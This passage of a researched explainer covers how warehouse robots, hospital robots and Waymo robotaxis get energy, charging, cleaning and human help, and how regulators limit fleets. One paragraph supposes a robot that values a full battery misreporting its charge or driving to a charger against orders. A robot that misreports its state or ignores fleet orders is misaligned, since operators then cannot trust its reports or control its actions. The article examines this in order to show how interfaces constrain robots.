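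Niu and Notomista suggest flying outdoor drones at different altitudes so they do not block each other. That would remove this conflict, but engineers still have to decide in advance which limit to relax when another conflict arises. Relaxing the energy limit may strand a robot, while relaxing the collision limit could let it drive into someone on its way to the charger. For a ground robot, stranding is usually the better outcome, but a drone also needs enough energy to land safely.

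## How warehouse fleets share chargers

Niu and Notomista's drones each calculated their own commands, and two of them blocked a third from reaching its charger. Warehouse robots can block each other in the same way, and they can run short of chargers. Engineers therefore often move the charging decision from the robot to a fleet manager, which has data on every battery and charger.

A recharge threshold that works for one robot can fail for a fleet that shares chargers. Suppose a warehouse has 40 robots and four chargers. Each robot uses 8 percentage points of charge per working hour, and a charger restores 80 points per hour. If all 40 start fully charged and go to charge at 20%, they all arrive after ten hours. Each needs an hour on a charger, so the last four robots wait nine hours. Work almost stops even though every robot followed a sensible rule. The 20% reserve may not last through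 the wait, because it is meant to get a robot to a charger, not to keep it running in a long queue.

### How many chargers a fleet needs

A robot in this warehouse needs six minutes of charging (8/80 of an hour) for every hour of work, so it spends 9.1% of its time charging (0.1/1.1). A group of 40 robots therefore needs 3.6 chargers on average. If no robot ever had to wait, each charger would be in use an average of 91% of the time with four chargers, or 73% with five.

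Robots still have to wait for chargers because they arrive at uneven intervals. A standard queueing model can estimate the delay if working time between charges averages ten hours and charging sessions average one hour, both with exponential distributions. With four chargers, the model predicts an average wait of about 40 minutes and an average queue of 2.3 robots. A fifth charger cuts the wait to 11 minutes and the queue to 0.7 robots. It also raises the average number of robots at work from 34.3 to 35.8, about the same gain as buying one or two more robots.

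A fleet manager can avoid most of this waiting without a fifth charger. Each robot works for ten hours and charges for one, which makes an 11-hour cycle, so the fleet manager could send one of the 40 robots to charge every 16.5 minutes. Each of the four chargers would then receive a robot every 66 minutes and take 60 minutes to charge it. To set up this pattern on the first day, the fleet manager would have to send some robots to charge long before they reached 20%, the threshold at which they would go on their own.

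### How Open-RMF plans a charge

Open-RMF is a fleet manager whose charging rules are unusually easy to follow, because it is open source and its developers answer questions about the code in detail. It began in 2018, with funding from Singapore's Ministry of Health, to let robots from different makers share hospitals. Users have since tried or deployed it in airports, hotels and libraries. Its developers see warehouses as a place to expand, so it is not typical warehouse software.

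When a user requests a task, a dispatcher invites bids from "fleet adapters", the programs that connect each fleet to Open-RMF, as OSRF's *Tasks in RMF* explains. In *How to use recharge_threshold?*, a developer stresses that the fleet adapter places the bid, not the individual robot. The adapter combines the new task with all the tasks already queued for its robots, then looks for the assignment that finishes them soonest.

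The task planner checks the battery as it builds these assignments. A developer set out the steps in reply to RDaneelOlivav (2022), in *How doe sthe automatic go to battery task work?*. Take a robot with 45% charge and a recharge threshold of 20%:

1. The planner predicts the charge after the first task. If the task uses 15 points, the robot will finish with 30%, which is above the threshold, so the task can go ahead.
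2. A second task of the same size would leave 15%, which is too low. The planner then checks whether the robot could do the task if it recharged first. Starting from 100%, it would finish with 85%, so the planner inserts a charging task before the second task.
3. A third task needs 85 points. Even a full charge would leave only 15%, so the planner discards any sequence in which this robot does that task.

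During an inserted charging task, the robot drives to its assigned charger and waits there until its charge passes a level that the operator can set, according to a developer's reply to TheConstructAi (2022) in *How to trigger a Charger search and aproach*. It then starts its next task.

The software checks idle robots separately. At regular intervals, it estimates how much charge a robot would have left if it drove to its charger now, and sends the robot if the estimate is no higher than the threshold multiplied by a safety factor. With a threshold of 20% and a safety factor of 1.2, for example, it sends the robot when the estimate falls to 24%. Like the calculated threshold for a single robot, this rule makes a distant robot leave earlier than a nearby one.

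### Why the robot finishes its task first

The idle check never runs if robots are always busy. The user alex-roba described this problem in 2024 in *Apply the Safety Factor for Retreating to Charger During Continuous Tasks*. Each robot received a new task as soon as it finished the last one. The planner still inserted charging tasks, but without the safety factor. Because the chargers were far from the working area, a robot could be close to its critical battery level by the time it left to charge.

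alex-roba asked for the safety factor to apply during continuous work as well. A developer first took this as a request to interrupt active tasks and replied that the current generation of Open-RMF could not feasibly do so. A robot may be carrying a load that makes it physically impossible to dock, and some tasks consist of steps that the robot must complete without a break. Once alex-roba had explained the problem, the developer agreed that the software should also check the safety margin between tasks and opened a ticket to track the change.

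The developer also suggested breaking a long task into smaller ones, so that the planner has more chances to insert a charge. This is safe only if each break comes when the robot has put down its load and could start any other task. cwrx777 (2024), in *Automatic charging behaviour*, described a delivery split into four tasks, with the pickup of a cart in one and the drop-off in the next. The developer warned that Open-RMF treats every task as independent. If the battery ran low after the pickup, the software might send the robot to its charger with the cart still on top, or assign the four tasks in the wrong order. The developer recommended using a single task with several phases instead.

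This rule gives the task priority over the battery once a task has begun. The prediction at the start therefore matters more, because a lift that takes longer than expected or a detour around a blocked corridor uses charge that the planner did not allow for. The energy constraints in the previous section let a robot change its movements throughout a task, but they would need an extra rule to stop it from arriving at a charger while still carrying a cart.

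### How a fleet manager orders a charge

A fleet manager needs a way to read each robot's battery level and tell the robot to charge. VDA 5050 is a common, voluntary interface for this, written by two German industry associations, VDA for carmakers and VDMA for engineering firms. VDA (2026) announced version 3.0 in April and said the purpose was to run a mixed fleet of robots with a single control system.

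Under VDA's *Interface for the Communication between Mobile Robots and a Fleet Control* (2026), each robot sends a status message whenever something important changes, and at least every 30 seconds. The message gives the battery's state of charge as a percentage and shows whether the robot is charging. It can also include the battery's health and the robot's remaining range.

The fleet manager sends the robot orders, each containing a route and the actions to perform along it. One of these actions is "startCharging". The robot may charge while parked or while driving along a special charging lane. The fleet manager can also send "startCharging" or "stopCharging" to be carried out immediately. The robot is responsible for preventing an overcharge, and either the robot or the charging station can end the session when the battery is full.

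VDA lists energy management among the fleet manager's basic functions and allows a charging order to interrupt a transport order. This is more flexible than Open-RMF's current rule, but the interface does not specify when the fleet manager should interrupt a transport order. The robot's status message can include its current load, so a fleet manager could check for a pallet before sending the robot to charge.

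VDA classes a low battery as an "urgent" problem, which needs immediate attention but does not stop the robot from continuing its order or accepting new ones. The robot must not delete its order because of this or any other problem. A robot under automatic control therefore reports the low battery and keeps working until it receives another order or can no longer continue.

A low battery may prompt a robot to act without an order in one case. The fleet manager can put a robot into hibernation, during which it does not move and ignores every command except to wake up. If its battery becomes critically low, it may wake itself, but only to report an error.

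### Requesting a charger

Open-RMF was originally built on the assumption that each robot has its own charger, according to OSRF's documentation. Operators with fewer chargers than robots can use dynamic charging, which rotates the robots through the chargers according to the time of day.

The timetable has to leave time for robots to change places, because Open-RMF does not check that the charger is free. In *Dynamic Charging* (2024), the developer DDDWY gives an example in which one robot leaves a charger at 00:50 and the next arrives at 01:00. The operator must also make each turn long enough for a useful charge, but short enough that the waiting robots don't run flat. In DDDWY's settings, a 24 amp-hour battery charges at 5 amps, so going from 20% to full would take almost four hours. An hour on the charger would restore about 21 percentage points, so two such robots could share a charger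 in one-hour turns only if each used no more than that in an hour of work.

Another user in the same discussion let the software choose the nearest charger. When two robots were close to the same one, both selected it, even though others were free. A developer suggested making the lanes near the charger exclusive, so that only one robot could enter at a time. This would keep the robots' plans from conflicting, but the second robot would still wait for the occupied charger instead of looking for a free one.

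A newer part of Open-RMF, a reservation program, handles charger sharing better. Chakravarty's *Open-RMF and the Challenge of Resource Contention in Large-Scale Robot Fleets* describes how each robot's fleet adapter sends the program a list of acceptable places. Suppose robot 2 can use charger 1 or charger 2, but robots 1 and 3 occupy them. The program adds robot 2 to both queues and sends it to a waiting spot. When robot 3 leaves charger 2, the program assigns that charger to robot 2 and removes robot 2's request from the queue for charger 1.

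The charger queues are first come, first served, and a low battery does not move a robot up the queue. A robot that requests a charger at 60% charge gets the next free one ahead of a robot that requests it a minute later at 12%. An operator could reduce the risk of a robot running out of power while it waits by making robots request charging earlier.

Chakravarty also describes a prototype that books chargers by time. A robot might be able to use one charger from 3:00 to 4:00 or another from 3:20 to 4:20, and each option carries a penalty, such as the distance to the charger. The program can quickly check whether any arrangement satisfies all the requests, but takes longer to find the one with the lowest total penalty. Open-RMF's *Interop SIG, 06 August 2026* (2026) announced a demonstration of another prototype, which chooses among alternative destinations, prevents overlapping assignments,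 and queues or parks robots that cannot proceed. Open-RMF's roadmap includes reservations of shared resources and tasks that can pause and resume, but has no firm timetable for them.

VDA 5050 lets an operator mark an area as a "release" zone, which a robot may enter only with the fleet manager's permission. An operator could use such a zone to control every robot's access to a charger, though the standard does not require one there. The fleet manager can grant, queue or reject a robot's request to enter, and if no answer comes in time, the robot must stay out. Permission can expire, and the fleet manager can withdraw it. A robot already inside then stops, continues or leaves, depending on how the operator set up the zone.

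In these reservation systems, a robot can request a charger but cannot claim one. It has no message for overruling another robot's booking, reserving a second charger in case the first fails, or refusing an order to leave. If a robot's software put a very high value on a full battery, the robot could act on that through the interface only by asking more often or misreporting its charge. This preference would not make much difference to the fleet unless the robot's designers gave it some other way to act, such as driving to the charger against orders.

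### Charging whenever a robot is idle

Robots can top up whenever they are idle instead of waiting for the threshold. Open-RMF supports this with a charging task that has no end point. According to ROS's *Class ChargeBattery*, the task can run while a robot is idle and stop automatically when a task request comes in.

Topping up does not change how much energy the work requires. If the 40 robots each charged for six minutes after every hour of work, they would still need 3.6 chargers on average. In the queueing model with four chargers, each wait would be a tenth as long, about four minutes, but robots would queue ten times as often, so just as many would be waiting at any moment. They would also spend more time driving to chargers and docking.

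The benefit comes from charging robots when they would otherwise be idle. Suppose each robot is idle for ten minutes of every hour. It uses 6.7 points of charge in the other 50 minutes and needs five minutes to restore them, so charging takes no working time if a charger is nearby and available. The fleet now needs 200 charger-minutes per hour, which four chargers can supply at 83% use.

This works only if the robots are idle at different times. If they all stop for the same ten-minute break, four chargers provide only 40 of the 200 minutes the robots need. Four fully charged robots with no work could also occupy all the chargers while a fifth waits with an almost empty battery, unless the fleet manager moves a charged one.

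Keeping every battery full also wears batteries out faster. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Fleet-Level Battery-Health-Aware Scheduling for Autonomous Mobile Robots*, built a scheduler that takes this into account. It decides which robot does each task, in what order, and when, where and how fast each robot charges. Its estimate of the battery wear from one charging session is

αt + βsw

Here t is the charging time, s is the charge level afterwards and w is how long the robot then waits before its next task. The constants α and β set how much wear comes from charging and from waiting, and α is different for each charging speed. A two-hour wait adds 1.8β of wear at 90% charge and 1.0β at 50%, so the scheduler can reduce wear by stopping charging early if the robot has no work soon.

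The scheduler minimises a weighted total of battery wear, time spent waiting for chargers and late deliveries, with an extra penalty based on the most worn robot in the fleet. It must also ensure that no two robots use the same charger at once and that every robot can finish its task, or reach its charger, without using its battery reserve. The scheduler may therefore delay a delivery to save energy, but it may not let a robot use its reserve to meet a deadline.

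Li and colleagues' scheduler reduced estimated battery wear by up to 54% compared with a simple rule that sends the nearest available robot. That figure is the best case and comes from a formula for wear, so real batteries might show a smaller gain. The team also split the problem into a plan for the whole fleet and smaller plans for each robot, which produced nearly as good a result more than 20 times faster in the largest cases.

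### Shared chargers in a simulated hospital

*A State Based Dispatch Controller for Hospital Delivery Robots* (Siwek and Świetlicka, 2026) simulates charging alongside the other services that a fleet shares, using 33,079 transport requests from the University Medical Center Freiburg. The controller gives a robot a job only if several conditions are met, including enough time before the deadline, enough robots left in reserve, and short enough queues at the lifts and service stations. In the main version, a robot goes to charge after a job if its battery is at 25% or less. The software also checks the battery before each job and rejects any job that would need more than a full charge, much as Open-RMF's planner does.

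The main version has two 2-kilowatt chargers, each delivering 1.8 kilowatts to a battery after losses. A robot uses 1.5 kilowatts on a job, so every hour of work requires 50 minutes of charging. If four robots always had work waiting, they would need 91% of the two chargers' combined time, the same share as in the 40-robot warehouse, and would sometimes have to queue.

In the main comparison, replacing some human deliveries with two robots raised the share of late or incomplete requests by 0.37 percentage points, even though each robot could have its own charger. This was partly because the robots also needed lifts, cleaning and help from staff. A fleet manager that tracked only batteries would not account for the time robots spent waiting for these.

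Many studies leave out batteries. *Job Scheduling with Battery Recharging Constraints* (2026) cites a review by Fragapane and colleagues, who found that fewer than 4% of planning papers on autonomous mobile robots explicitly address battery limits. The paper also describes a scheduling study in which each charging session has a fixed set-up time, so robots that top up very often lose more time to set-up. Neither Li and colleagues nor Siwek and Świetlicka used charging records from a working fleet, so their results are better evidence of how schedules compare than of how long robots in real warehouses wait.

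### Blocked chargers and lost connections

Robots can get stuck in a shared charging area even when every charger works. Suppose a fully charged robot has to leave through a narrow aisle where the next robot is waiting for the charger. Neither can move until the other does, which engineers call a deadlock. Chakravarty's reservation system reduces this risk by sending waiting robots to parking spots, and it needs at least as many spots as there are robots. VDA makes the fleet manager responsible for detecting and resolving deadlocks but lets the fleet manager's developers choose the method.

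If something blocks the way to a charger, a VDA 5050 robot reports that it cannot reach that point in its order and waits for instructions. It must not try again by itself. If it reaches the charger but cannot start charging, it can wait for the fleet manager or a person to order another attempt. Unlike the Hopkins automaton, it cannot choose its next charger itself. The fleet manager can usually make a better choice because it tracks which chargers are free, but the robot may run out of battery if no instruction comes.

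A broken robot can also keep others from using a charger. *Handling Robot Breakdowns in Open RMF* (2025) recommends "decommissioning" the robot, which stops Open-RMF from giving it more tasks and lets the operator reassign those in its queue. Open-RMF cannot reassign the task already under way, and decommissioning does not physically remove the robot from the charger. VDA 5050 has a related safeguard for release zones, which robots need permission to enter. After withdrawing permission, the fleet manager must treat it as still in force until the robot confirms the withdrawal. This prevents a second robot from driving into an occupied space, but a robot that has stopped communicating can keep the space reserved.

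The fleet manager is a single point of failure. Under VDA 5050, a robot that loses its connection keeps its order and continues to the last point the fleet manager released to it. If the fleet manager in the 40-robot warehouse failed, robots on the four chargers could finish charging but would receive no order to leave. The others would stop at the ends of their released routes, and any that needed permission to enter the charging area would have to stay outside.

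If engineers programmed each robot to find a charger by itself during a fleet manager outage, all the robots might head for the same four chargers, which is the problem the fleet manager normally prevents. A safer fallback would assign each robot a parking spot in advance and let only a few go to charge. The rest would run down until the fleet manager or a person could help them.

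## How driverless cars get energy, cleaning and help

A warehouse robot that stops at the end of its released route blocks an aisle that its owner controls, whereas a robotaxi, a driverless car that carries paying passengers, stops on a public street, perhaps with a passenger inside and a bus behind it. A robotaxi also parks and charges near people who have no contract with its operator. Waymo runs the leading robotaxi service in the United States, and its documents describe much of how its cars get energy, cleaning and help.

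### A robotaxi's day

Waymo reported in *Advice, not control* (2026) that its fleet of 3,000 vehicles drove over four million miles and gave over 400,000 rides each week. That averages about 19 rides and 190 miles (306 km) per car per day. A car that used 0.3 kilowatt-hours (kWh) per kilometre, including the power for its sensors and computers, would need 92 kWh for an average day. With an 80 kWh battery, it would have to charge at least once a day and often twice.

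When a passenger requests a ride from a phone, fleet software chooses a car. It has to check that the car has enough charge to reach the passenger, complete the ride and drive to a depot, with a reserve left over. Suppose the example car has 20% charge, the passenger is 4 km away, the ride is 12 km, and the depot is 10 km from the drop-off point. Driving those 26 km would use 9.75 percentage points of charge, so the car would reach the depot with just over 10%. If its engineers want a 10% reserve, it can take the ride. But an hour in stationary traffic, with the sensors, computers and air conditioning drawing 2 kilowatts, would use another 2.5 points and take the car below its reserve. A cautious fleet manager would send this car to charge and give the ride to another.

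Passengers can also change how much charge a trip needs. Waymo's passenger safety plan, filed with the California Public Utilities Commission in *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), lets riders change their destination during a trip or even after they arrive. An extra 20 km would use 7.5 points of the made-up car's charge, most of its reserve. A robotaxi fleet therefore has to repeat the charge check whenever a passenger changes the route, whereas Open-RMF's planner can check a hospital robot's charge once, before a delivery.

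The car does all the driving, including the trip to the depot. Waymo uses cameras in the cabin to check whether the car is clean and to look for lost property. A car may have to return to a Waymo site so that a passenger can collect a phone left behind.

People do most of the work at the depot. *Take a look inside Waymo's largest robotaxi depot* (2026) describes a visit to the company's site in San Francisco's Bayview district, where contractors cleaned and charged the cars by hand. Jalopnik's *Puke And Poop Are Just Part Of The Nightmare* reports that each depot has about 70 workers and that passengers sometimes leave vomit or excrement in the cars. Waymo has advertised for an engineer to help automate exterior cleaning, sensor calibration and maintenance checks, which suggests that people still do much of this work too. Waymo's *Getting ready for more early riders in Phoenix* (2018) reports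 that local teams were already maintaining the vehicles and managing fleet logistics. Once a car has charged and passed its checks, the fleet software can assign it rides again.

By Pfeifer and Scheier's definition, these cars are not self-sufficient. A Roomba connects to its charger by itself, but a robotaxi at the Bayview depot can only drive up to the charger and wait for someone to plug it in, so without staff the fleet would stop within a day or so.

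### Why a car in trouble stops instead of driving to the depot

Unlike a vacuum cleaner with a flat battery, a car can't stop just anywhere. California's regulations define a minimal risk condition as a "low-risk operating condition" that a vehicle resorts to when its automated driving system fails, or when a human driver does not respond to a request to take over. With nobody at the wheel, this normally means that the car pulls over and stops. According to Waymo's filing, its cars must also be able to reach this state when they meet conditions outside their approved limits, such as widespread snow or ice on the road.

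The filing also explains how a car chooses where to stop. The software weighs the safety of passengers and other road users, parking law, rider convenience and the effect on traffic. It combines a live view of the kerb with a detailed map that shows, for example, the type of road. Waymo uses the same method for ordinary drop-offs and emergencies.

Losing contact with human helpers can also make a vehicle stop. In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how people assist their vehicles remotely. Interiano (2026) wrote in *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information* that an Aurora driverless truck would carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway, if nobody answered its request for help. Waymo replied that its cars can keep driving without a connection until they find a suitable place to pull over. Motional, another robotaxi company, wrote that its cars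 stay stopped if staff cannot solve the problem remotely, and that it may then send someone out.

A driverless car with a low battery may be safer stopping early than trying to reach its depot. Suppose the car is 10 km from the depot with 4% charge, enough for 10.7 km. If the gauge reads two percentage points too high, the car will run out after 5.3 km, in whatever lane it is using. If it pulls over now, it can choose where to stop and keep some power for its warning lights, cameras and radio link. Stopping early means the company pays for a recovery trip and loses a ride, but passengers and other drivers bear much of the risk if the car continues. The case for stopping is usually stronger when the car has a fault, because driving to the workshop may rely on the part that has failed.

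Braking at once would make things worse on a railway crossing or in a fast lane, so the software may have to keep driving for a while to find a safer place. A robotaxi's energy reserve therefore has to cover this search as well as the trip to the depot. California's definition does not mention batteries, and a low charge is not in itself a failure of the driving system. In a well-run fleet, the software sends the car to charge long before it has to look for somewhere to stop.

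### The car asks, a person answers, the car acts

When a Waymo meets something its software cannot interpret with confidence, it can send a question to a person. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of a construction site with an unusual arrangement of cones. The exchange runs as follows:

1. The car sends a request to confirm which lane the cones close.
2. An available agent looks at live video and a three-dimensional model of the scene, and can rewind the video.
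3. The agent answers the question. In harder cases, the agent may ask the car to use a particular lane or propose a path for it.
4. The car's software compares the answer with what its sensors currently detect, then follows the advice, delays it or rejects it.

The car keeps making its own decisions during a request for help. Waymo told Senator Markey that its cars resolve the vast majority of their requests before an agent replies. In one recorded case, an agent proposed a path, but the car waited before taking it because a cyclist was about to cross. Some requests are about upkeep instead of driving, and have an agent check whether the cabin is empty or clean.

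In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any one time to answer questions from its cars, or one for every 43 cars. After answering a question, each agent returns to a common pool to wait for the next car. Few agents are enough as long as questions are short and arrive at different times. Similarly, warehouse robots can share a few chargers if their charging sessions are short and happen at different times.

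If advice isn't enough, a specialist team in the United States can prompt a stopped Waymo car to creep forward at 2 mph, to move it out of a traffic lane and onto the shoulder of a fast road. As of February 2026, Waymo had never used this tool outside training. According to Tesla's letter to the senator, its operators can take direct control of a car that is stationary or nearly so and drive it at up to 10 mph, but only after every other option has failed. Tesla says this allows a badly placed car to be moved without waiting for a member of staff or a first responder. According to Changing Lanes, a transport newsletter, the Chinese companies Baidu Apollo Go and WeRide also use remote driving, while Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, gives advice much as Waymo does.

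The companies' assurance that their cars ignore dangerous advice deserves some caution. The certification body TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's programme in 2025, including a several-day visit to one of its centres, and confirmed that it followed the industry's best-practice guide. The audit is good evidence about training and procedures, but it cannot show that the software will catch every wrong answer. Senator Markey's office noted that every company in its inquiry gave the same assurance, and that a federal investigation of a Waymo incident casts doubt on it.

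Some critics also dispute the line between advising a car and driving it. Koopman, in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, argues that a single input can make someone a driver. On that view, a Waymo that asks for help may drop for some tens of seconds to a level of automation at which a human is responsible, then return to driving itself. The dispute affects who is liable after a crash more than how much help the cars seek. Either way, the operator has to supply enough human attention as well as electricity to keep its robotaxis running.

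### Honking in a San Francisco parking lot

In July 2024, Waymo began using a parking lot in San Francisco's South of Market district for cars waiting between rides. According to AI Incident Database's *Self-driving Waymo cars keep SF residents awake all night* (2024), the empty cars honked at each other as they tried to park, which kept neighbours awake in the early hours.

A recent safety feature caused the honking. A Waymo spokesperson quoted by GM Authority (2024) said the car honked when another vehicle reversed too close to it. This warned human drivers on the street, but in a tight lot full of empty Waymos, nearly every parking manoeuvre could set it off. The company said it had not expected this to happen so often in its own lots and had updated the software. The Independent watched a livestream of the lot that week and saw scores of cars manoeuvring around each other without mass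 honking.

Each car had a parking place to reach and a rule meant to protect it from a bump. Neither car was seeking more space than it needed. The designers had limited the rule badly, because it accounted for how close another car was but not for where the two cars were or who would hear the horn. They could correct it safely, since the only risk was a low-speed scrape between two of the company's own vehicles.

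### Charging at night in Santa Monica

Waymo has had more trouble over two charging lots on Broadway in Santa Monica, which it began using in late 2024 for cars that serve the Los Angeles area. The charging company Voltera Power runs the lots. Hall (2026) reports in *Court Rules for Waymo in Santa Monica Legal Dispute* that neighbours complained about reversing beeps, humming, noise from workers late at night, flashing lights and traffic in the alley.

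In November 2025, the city council voted 6–0 to order Voltera to end overnight operations, from 11 p.m. to 6 a.m., according to *Lawsuits fly in dispute over Waymo's Santa Monica charging station* (Ferris, 2026). Waymo did not comply and sued the city on 17 December, arguing that its use of the lots was lawful. A week later, the city asked a court to declare the lots a public nuisance.

FOX 11 Los Angeles' *Santa Monica residents, citizens group join legal fight against Waymo 'nuisance'* (2026) reports Waymo's claim that it had tried to reduce the disturbance by paying for software updates and noise barriers and changing how its vehicles behaved at the lots. On 27 July 2026, a Los Angeles County judge accepted that Waymo had made such efforts but found that they had not removed the nuisance, and barred the company from operating the lots overnight until the trial. According to the City of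 Santa Monica's *Court grants City's request for preliminary injunction pausing overnight operations* (2026), the judge reasoned that Waymo could still offer rides at night with cars charged during the day.

Closing the chargers for seven hours a day would cut their available time by 29%. If they were busy around the clock, Waymo would need 41% more of them to deliver the same energy in the remaining 17 hours, and more cars would be plugged in when passengers wanted them. The judge found that the harm to residents' sleep outweighed these drawbacks.

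Waymo appealed. The Court of Appeal temporarily paused the ban in August, and in September it extended the pause until it decides the appeal. Hall's report describes the ban as overturned, but the order it quotes only pauses the ban. The trial judge's findings still stood after the first pause, as City of Santa Monica's *Court of Appeal temporarily stays Waymo injunction* (2026) pointed out.

Waymo, not its cars, decided that they would charge on Broadway at 3 a.m. The company chose the lots and the hours because its fleet needed a great deal of energy close to its passengers, and that need grows with the number of rides it sells. Better software could make each car quieter, but it could not settle how much noise the neighbours should put up with, and the two sides went to court over that. If anything sought too much here, it was the business rather than the car. People can easily miss this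 distinction when they describe a fleet as hungry for power or space.

### The San Francisco power cut

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a power cut blacked out about a third of San Francisco, including traffic lights. Mijares Torres (2025), in *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage*, described cars stopping mid-ride across the city. Mission Local (2025) reported that Waymo suspended its service that evening and had the fleet back on the roads by Sunday afternoon.

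Waymo's cars were already programmed to treat a junction with dark traffic lights as a four-way stop. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in one day. But the cars sometimes sent requests for a person to confirm that it was safe to go. With so many lights out at once, the requests arrived faster than staff could answer them, and some cars waited in streets that were already full.

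A backlog like this can build up quickly. Suppose a team can answer 600 requests an hour and normally receives 400. If a power cut raises the number to 1,000 for one hour, 400 requests are left when the hour ends, and the last car in the queue waits 40 minutes unless it resolves the question by itself. Meanwhile it holds up other traffic, which may include other robotaxis. According to an analysis by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some of the stuck cars were blocking each other. The analysis suggested that a company that treats each vehicle as independent would find this hard to untangle, because staff may have to free the cars in a particular order.

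In one sense the cars did seek too much, since together they requested more human help than Waymo had available. But each request followed a rule that Waymo had introduced out of caution in its early deployment, when its fleet was smaller. The rule was reasonable for one car at a junction where the traffic lights were out, but nobody had adjusted it for hundreds of junctions losing their lights at once. Warehouse robots that all charge at 20% battery fail for the same reason.

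Waymo's remedy is to send its cars information about power cuts so that they can cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights are out. This will shorten the queue of requests for human help, but people will also check fewer crossings. The effect on safety depends on how often those checks changed what the car did. Senator Markey asked Waymo for that figure, but the company withheld it as confidential.

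Zoox described a different safeguard in its reply to the senator. It tracks how busy its remote staff are and can reduce the number of robotaxis available for rides when they have too much to do. Waymo did something similar by hand during the power cut, when it stopped taking passengers, told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves. Limiting the number of cars in service restricts the fleet's demand for help in advance, whereas a rule for each car can only restrict when that car requests help.

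### When a stopped car is in the way

A car that has reached a minimal risk condition can still be a nuisance or a hazard. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) reports that after a shooting in Austin in early 2026, a police officer had to get into a stopped Waymo and drive it out of the way. InsideEVs reports that three Waymos blocked one another on a San Francisco street until someone who appeared to be a company technician moved one of them.

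Waymo has several ways to clear a stopped car, all of which require people nearby to help or wait. Its staff can play recorded messages through the car's outside speakers, including a request for the driver behind to back up and make room. They can also authorise police to switch the car to manual driving, or send a roadside crew. Waymo tells passengers the crew will arrive within a few minutes.

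In these cases, the car's software gave up its trip when it could not find an acceptable way forward. Its designers wanted it to do this rather than pursue its goal at others' expense. But a stopped car still takes up road space and can delay an ambulance behind it, so the designers' limit dealt with the risks of moving better than the risks of stopping.

### Who sets the limits in late 2026

Waymo's fleet has grown from more than 2,500 vehicles in December 2025 to more than 3,800, in 14 cities, by Jalopnik's count. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles approves where and in what conditions the cars may drive, and the Public Utilities Commission reviews the passenger safety plan. Cities have much less authority, and San Francisco officials have little or none over Waymo's operations there, according to Understanding AI's *Waymo's investments in San Francisco may be paying off*.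 This helps explain why Santa Monica used nuisance law against the charging lots rather than the cars.

State approval of this kind depends mainly on whether a vehicle can drive and stop safely. The power cut exposed a weakness that appears only when many vehicles need help at the same time. Philip Koopman and Missy Cummings, who research automated vehicle safety, responded by calling for extra permit requirements for fleets above a certain size, so that operators must show they can cope with a large-scale failure. In the news report carried by LexisNexis (2025), Koopman said that an earthquake would have been a problem.

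Their proposal fits the evidence better than stricter rules for each car would. During the power cut, a single Waymo waiting for confirmation did little harm, and a rule shortening the wait would have helped only if the car could cross safely without an answer. A permit that depended on fleet size could require the company to have enough remote staff for a citywide emergency, or to cut service automatically when the queue of cars waiting for an answer grows too long.

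Markey is preparing a federal bill that would set standards for remote assistants' location and qualifications, connection delays, and reporting. His office's outline does not mention depots, but cities have begun to write their own rules for them. Santa Monica has adopted a framework for how fleet charging sites can operate next to homes.

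## Who repairs the robot, and what it may do for itself

At Waymo's depots, people plug in the cars, clean them and do much of the maintenance. Most other deployed robots also depend on people when a part wears out or a supply runs low. Software usually detects the fault and often makes the immediate decision to slow down or stop, but people still do almost all of the physical work and buying of parts. The main exception is changing batteries, which a few humanoid robots can now do themselves.

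### From a fault to a spare part

Suppose a warehouse robot's wheel bearing is wearing out. At startup, the robot can run a self-test that briefly spins each wheel and compares the motor's current with the normal value. If a healthy wheel draws 2 amps and this one draws 2.6, something is probably adding friction.

Wear prediction uses the same measurements over a longer period. If the current has risen by 0.1 amps a month to 2.6 amps, and the engineers allow up to 3 amps, the software can estimate that the bearing has four months left. The estimate assumes steady wear, but a bearing can deteriorate much faster near the end, so a careful engineer would replace it early. These predictions matter most where nobody is around to hear a noisy wheel. *Where are We in Lights-Out Manufacturing in 2026?* (Singh, 2026) connects unattended factories with proactive maintenance, which means servicing machines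 before they fail.

A robot can sometimes keep working after a fault. In a reduced-performance mode, the robot with the worn bearing might carry lighter loads at half speed until a technician is free. Walker S2, a factory humanoid from the Chinese company UBTECH, has something similar for its power supply. UBTECH says the robot monitors its batteries in real time and can switch between running on two batteries and one. This lets it change a battery without shutting down, and could also keep it working for a while if one battery failed.

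The American company Figure has also automated the decision of when a robot should leave the line. Robohorizon's *Figure's Humanoid Robots Now Work 24/7, Never Calling in Sick* (2026) describes robots that walk to a "triage area" when they have a hardware or software fault, while a replacement takes over. The faulty robot still needs to be repaired when it gets there. Humanoid.guide's *Figure AI humanoid robots complete 24-hour nonstop sorting run* notes that the evidence comes from Figure's own demonstration, not from a customer or an independent test. In May 2026, Figure livestreamed its robots sorting packages. The company had planned an eight-hour shift, but the robots had been working for more than 17 hours when Ticong (2026) reported on it in *Figure AI's Robots Work 17-Hour Shift, Sort 22,000 Packages*. This is fair evidence that a group of robots can keep a simple job going, but much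 weaker evidence about how often a robot breaks down or how long it then stays out of use.

Software that can report a worn bearing could also order a replacement if the owner gave it an account, a budget and a list of approved parts, but owners mostly have it notify a person instead. UBTECH's plant in Liuzhou, which has robots on its assembly line, began production in September 2026 and can make 10,000 humanoids a year, according to Gasgoo's *One Unit Rolls Off Every 10 Minutes as "Robots Making Robots" Takes Shape* (2026). Even there, the company chooses what the plant builds and who gets it, and a robot working in the plant does not acquire spare parts for itself.

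### Docks that people restock

Some household robots get more than electricity from their docks. A dock for a robot that vacuums and mops may empty the robot's dustbin into a larger bag, refill its water tank and wash its mop. Each service draws on a limited supply or fills a limited space. Suppose the dock holds 4 litres of clean water and each cleaning run uses half a litre, including washing the mop. After eight runs, the clean tank is empty and the dirty tank is nearly full. The robot can't carry either tank to a sink, so it sends the owner a message and stops mopping.

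Such a dock still needs the owner's attention, but less often. Its tank also limits how much water can leak, since a dock with a 4-litre tank can spill at most 4 litres. Some docks connect to the household plumbing instead, so the owner doesn't have to refill them, but a stuck valve could then flood the floor. Engineers therefore have to add a cut-off that a dock with a tank doesn't need.

### Humanoids that change their own batteries

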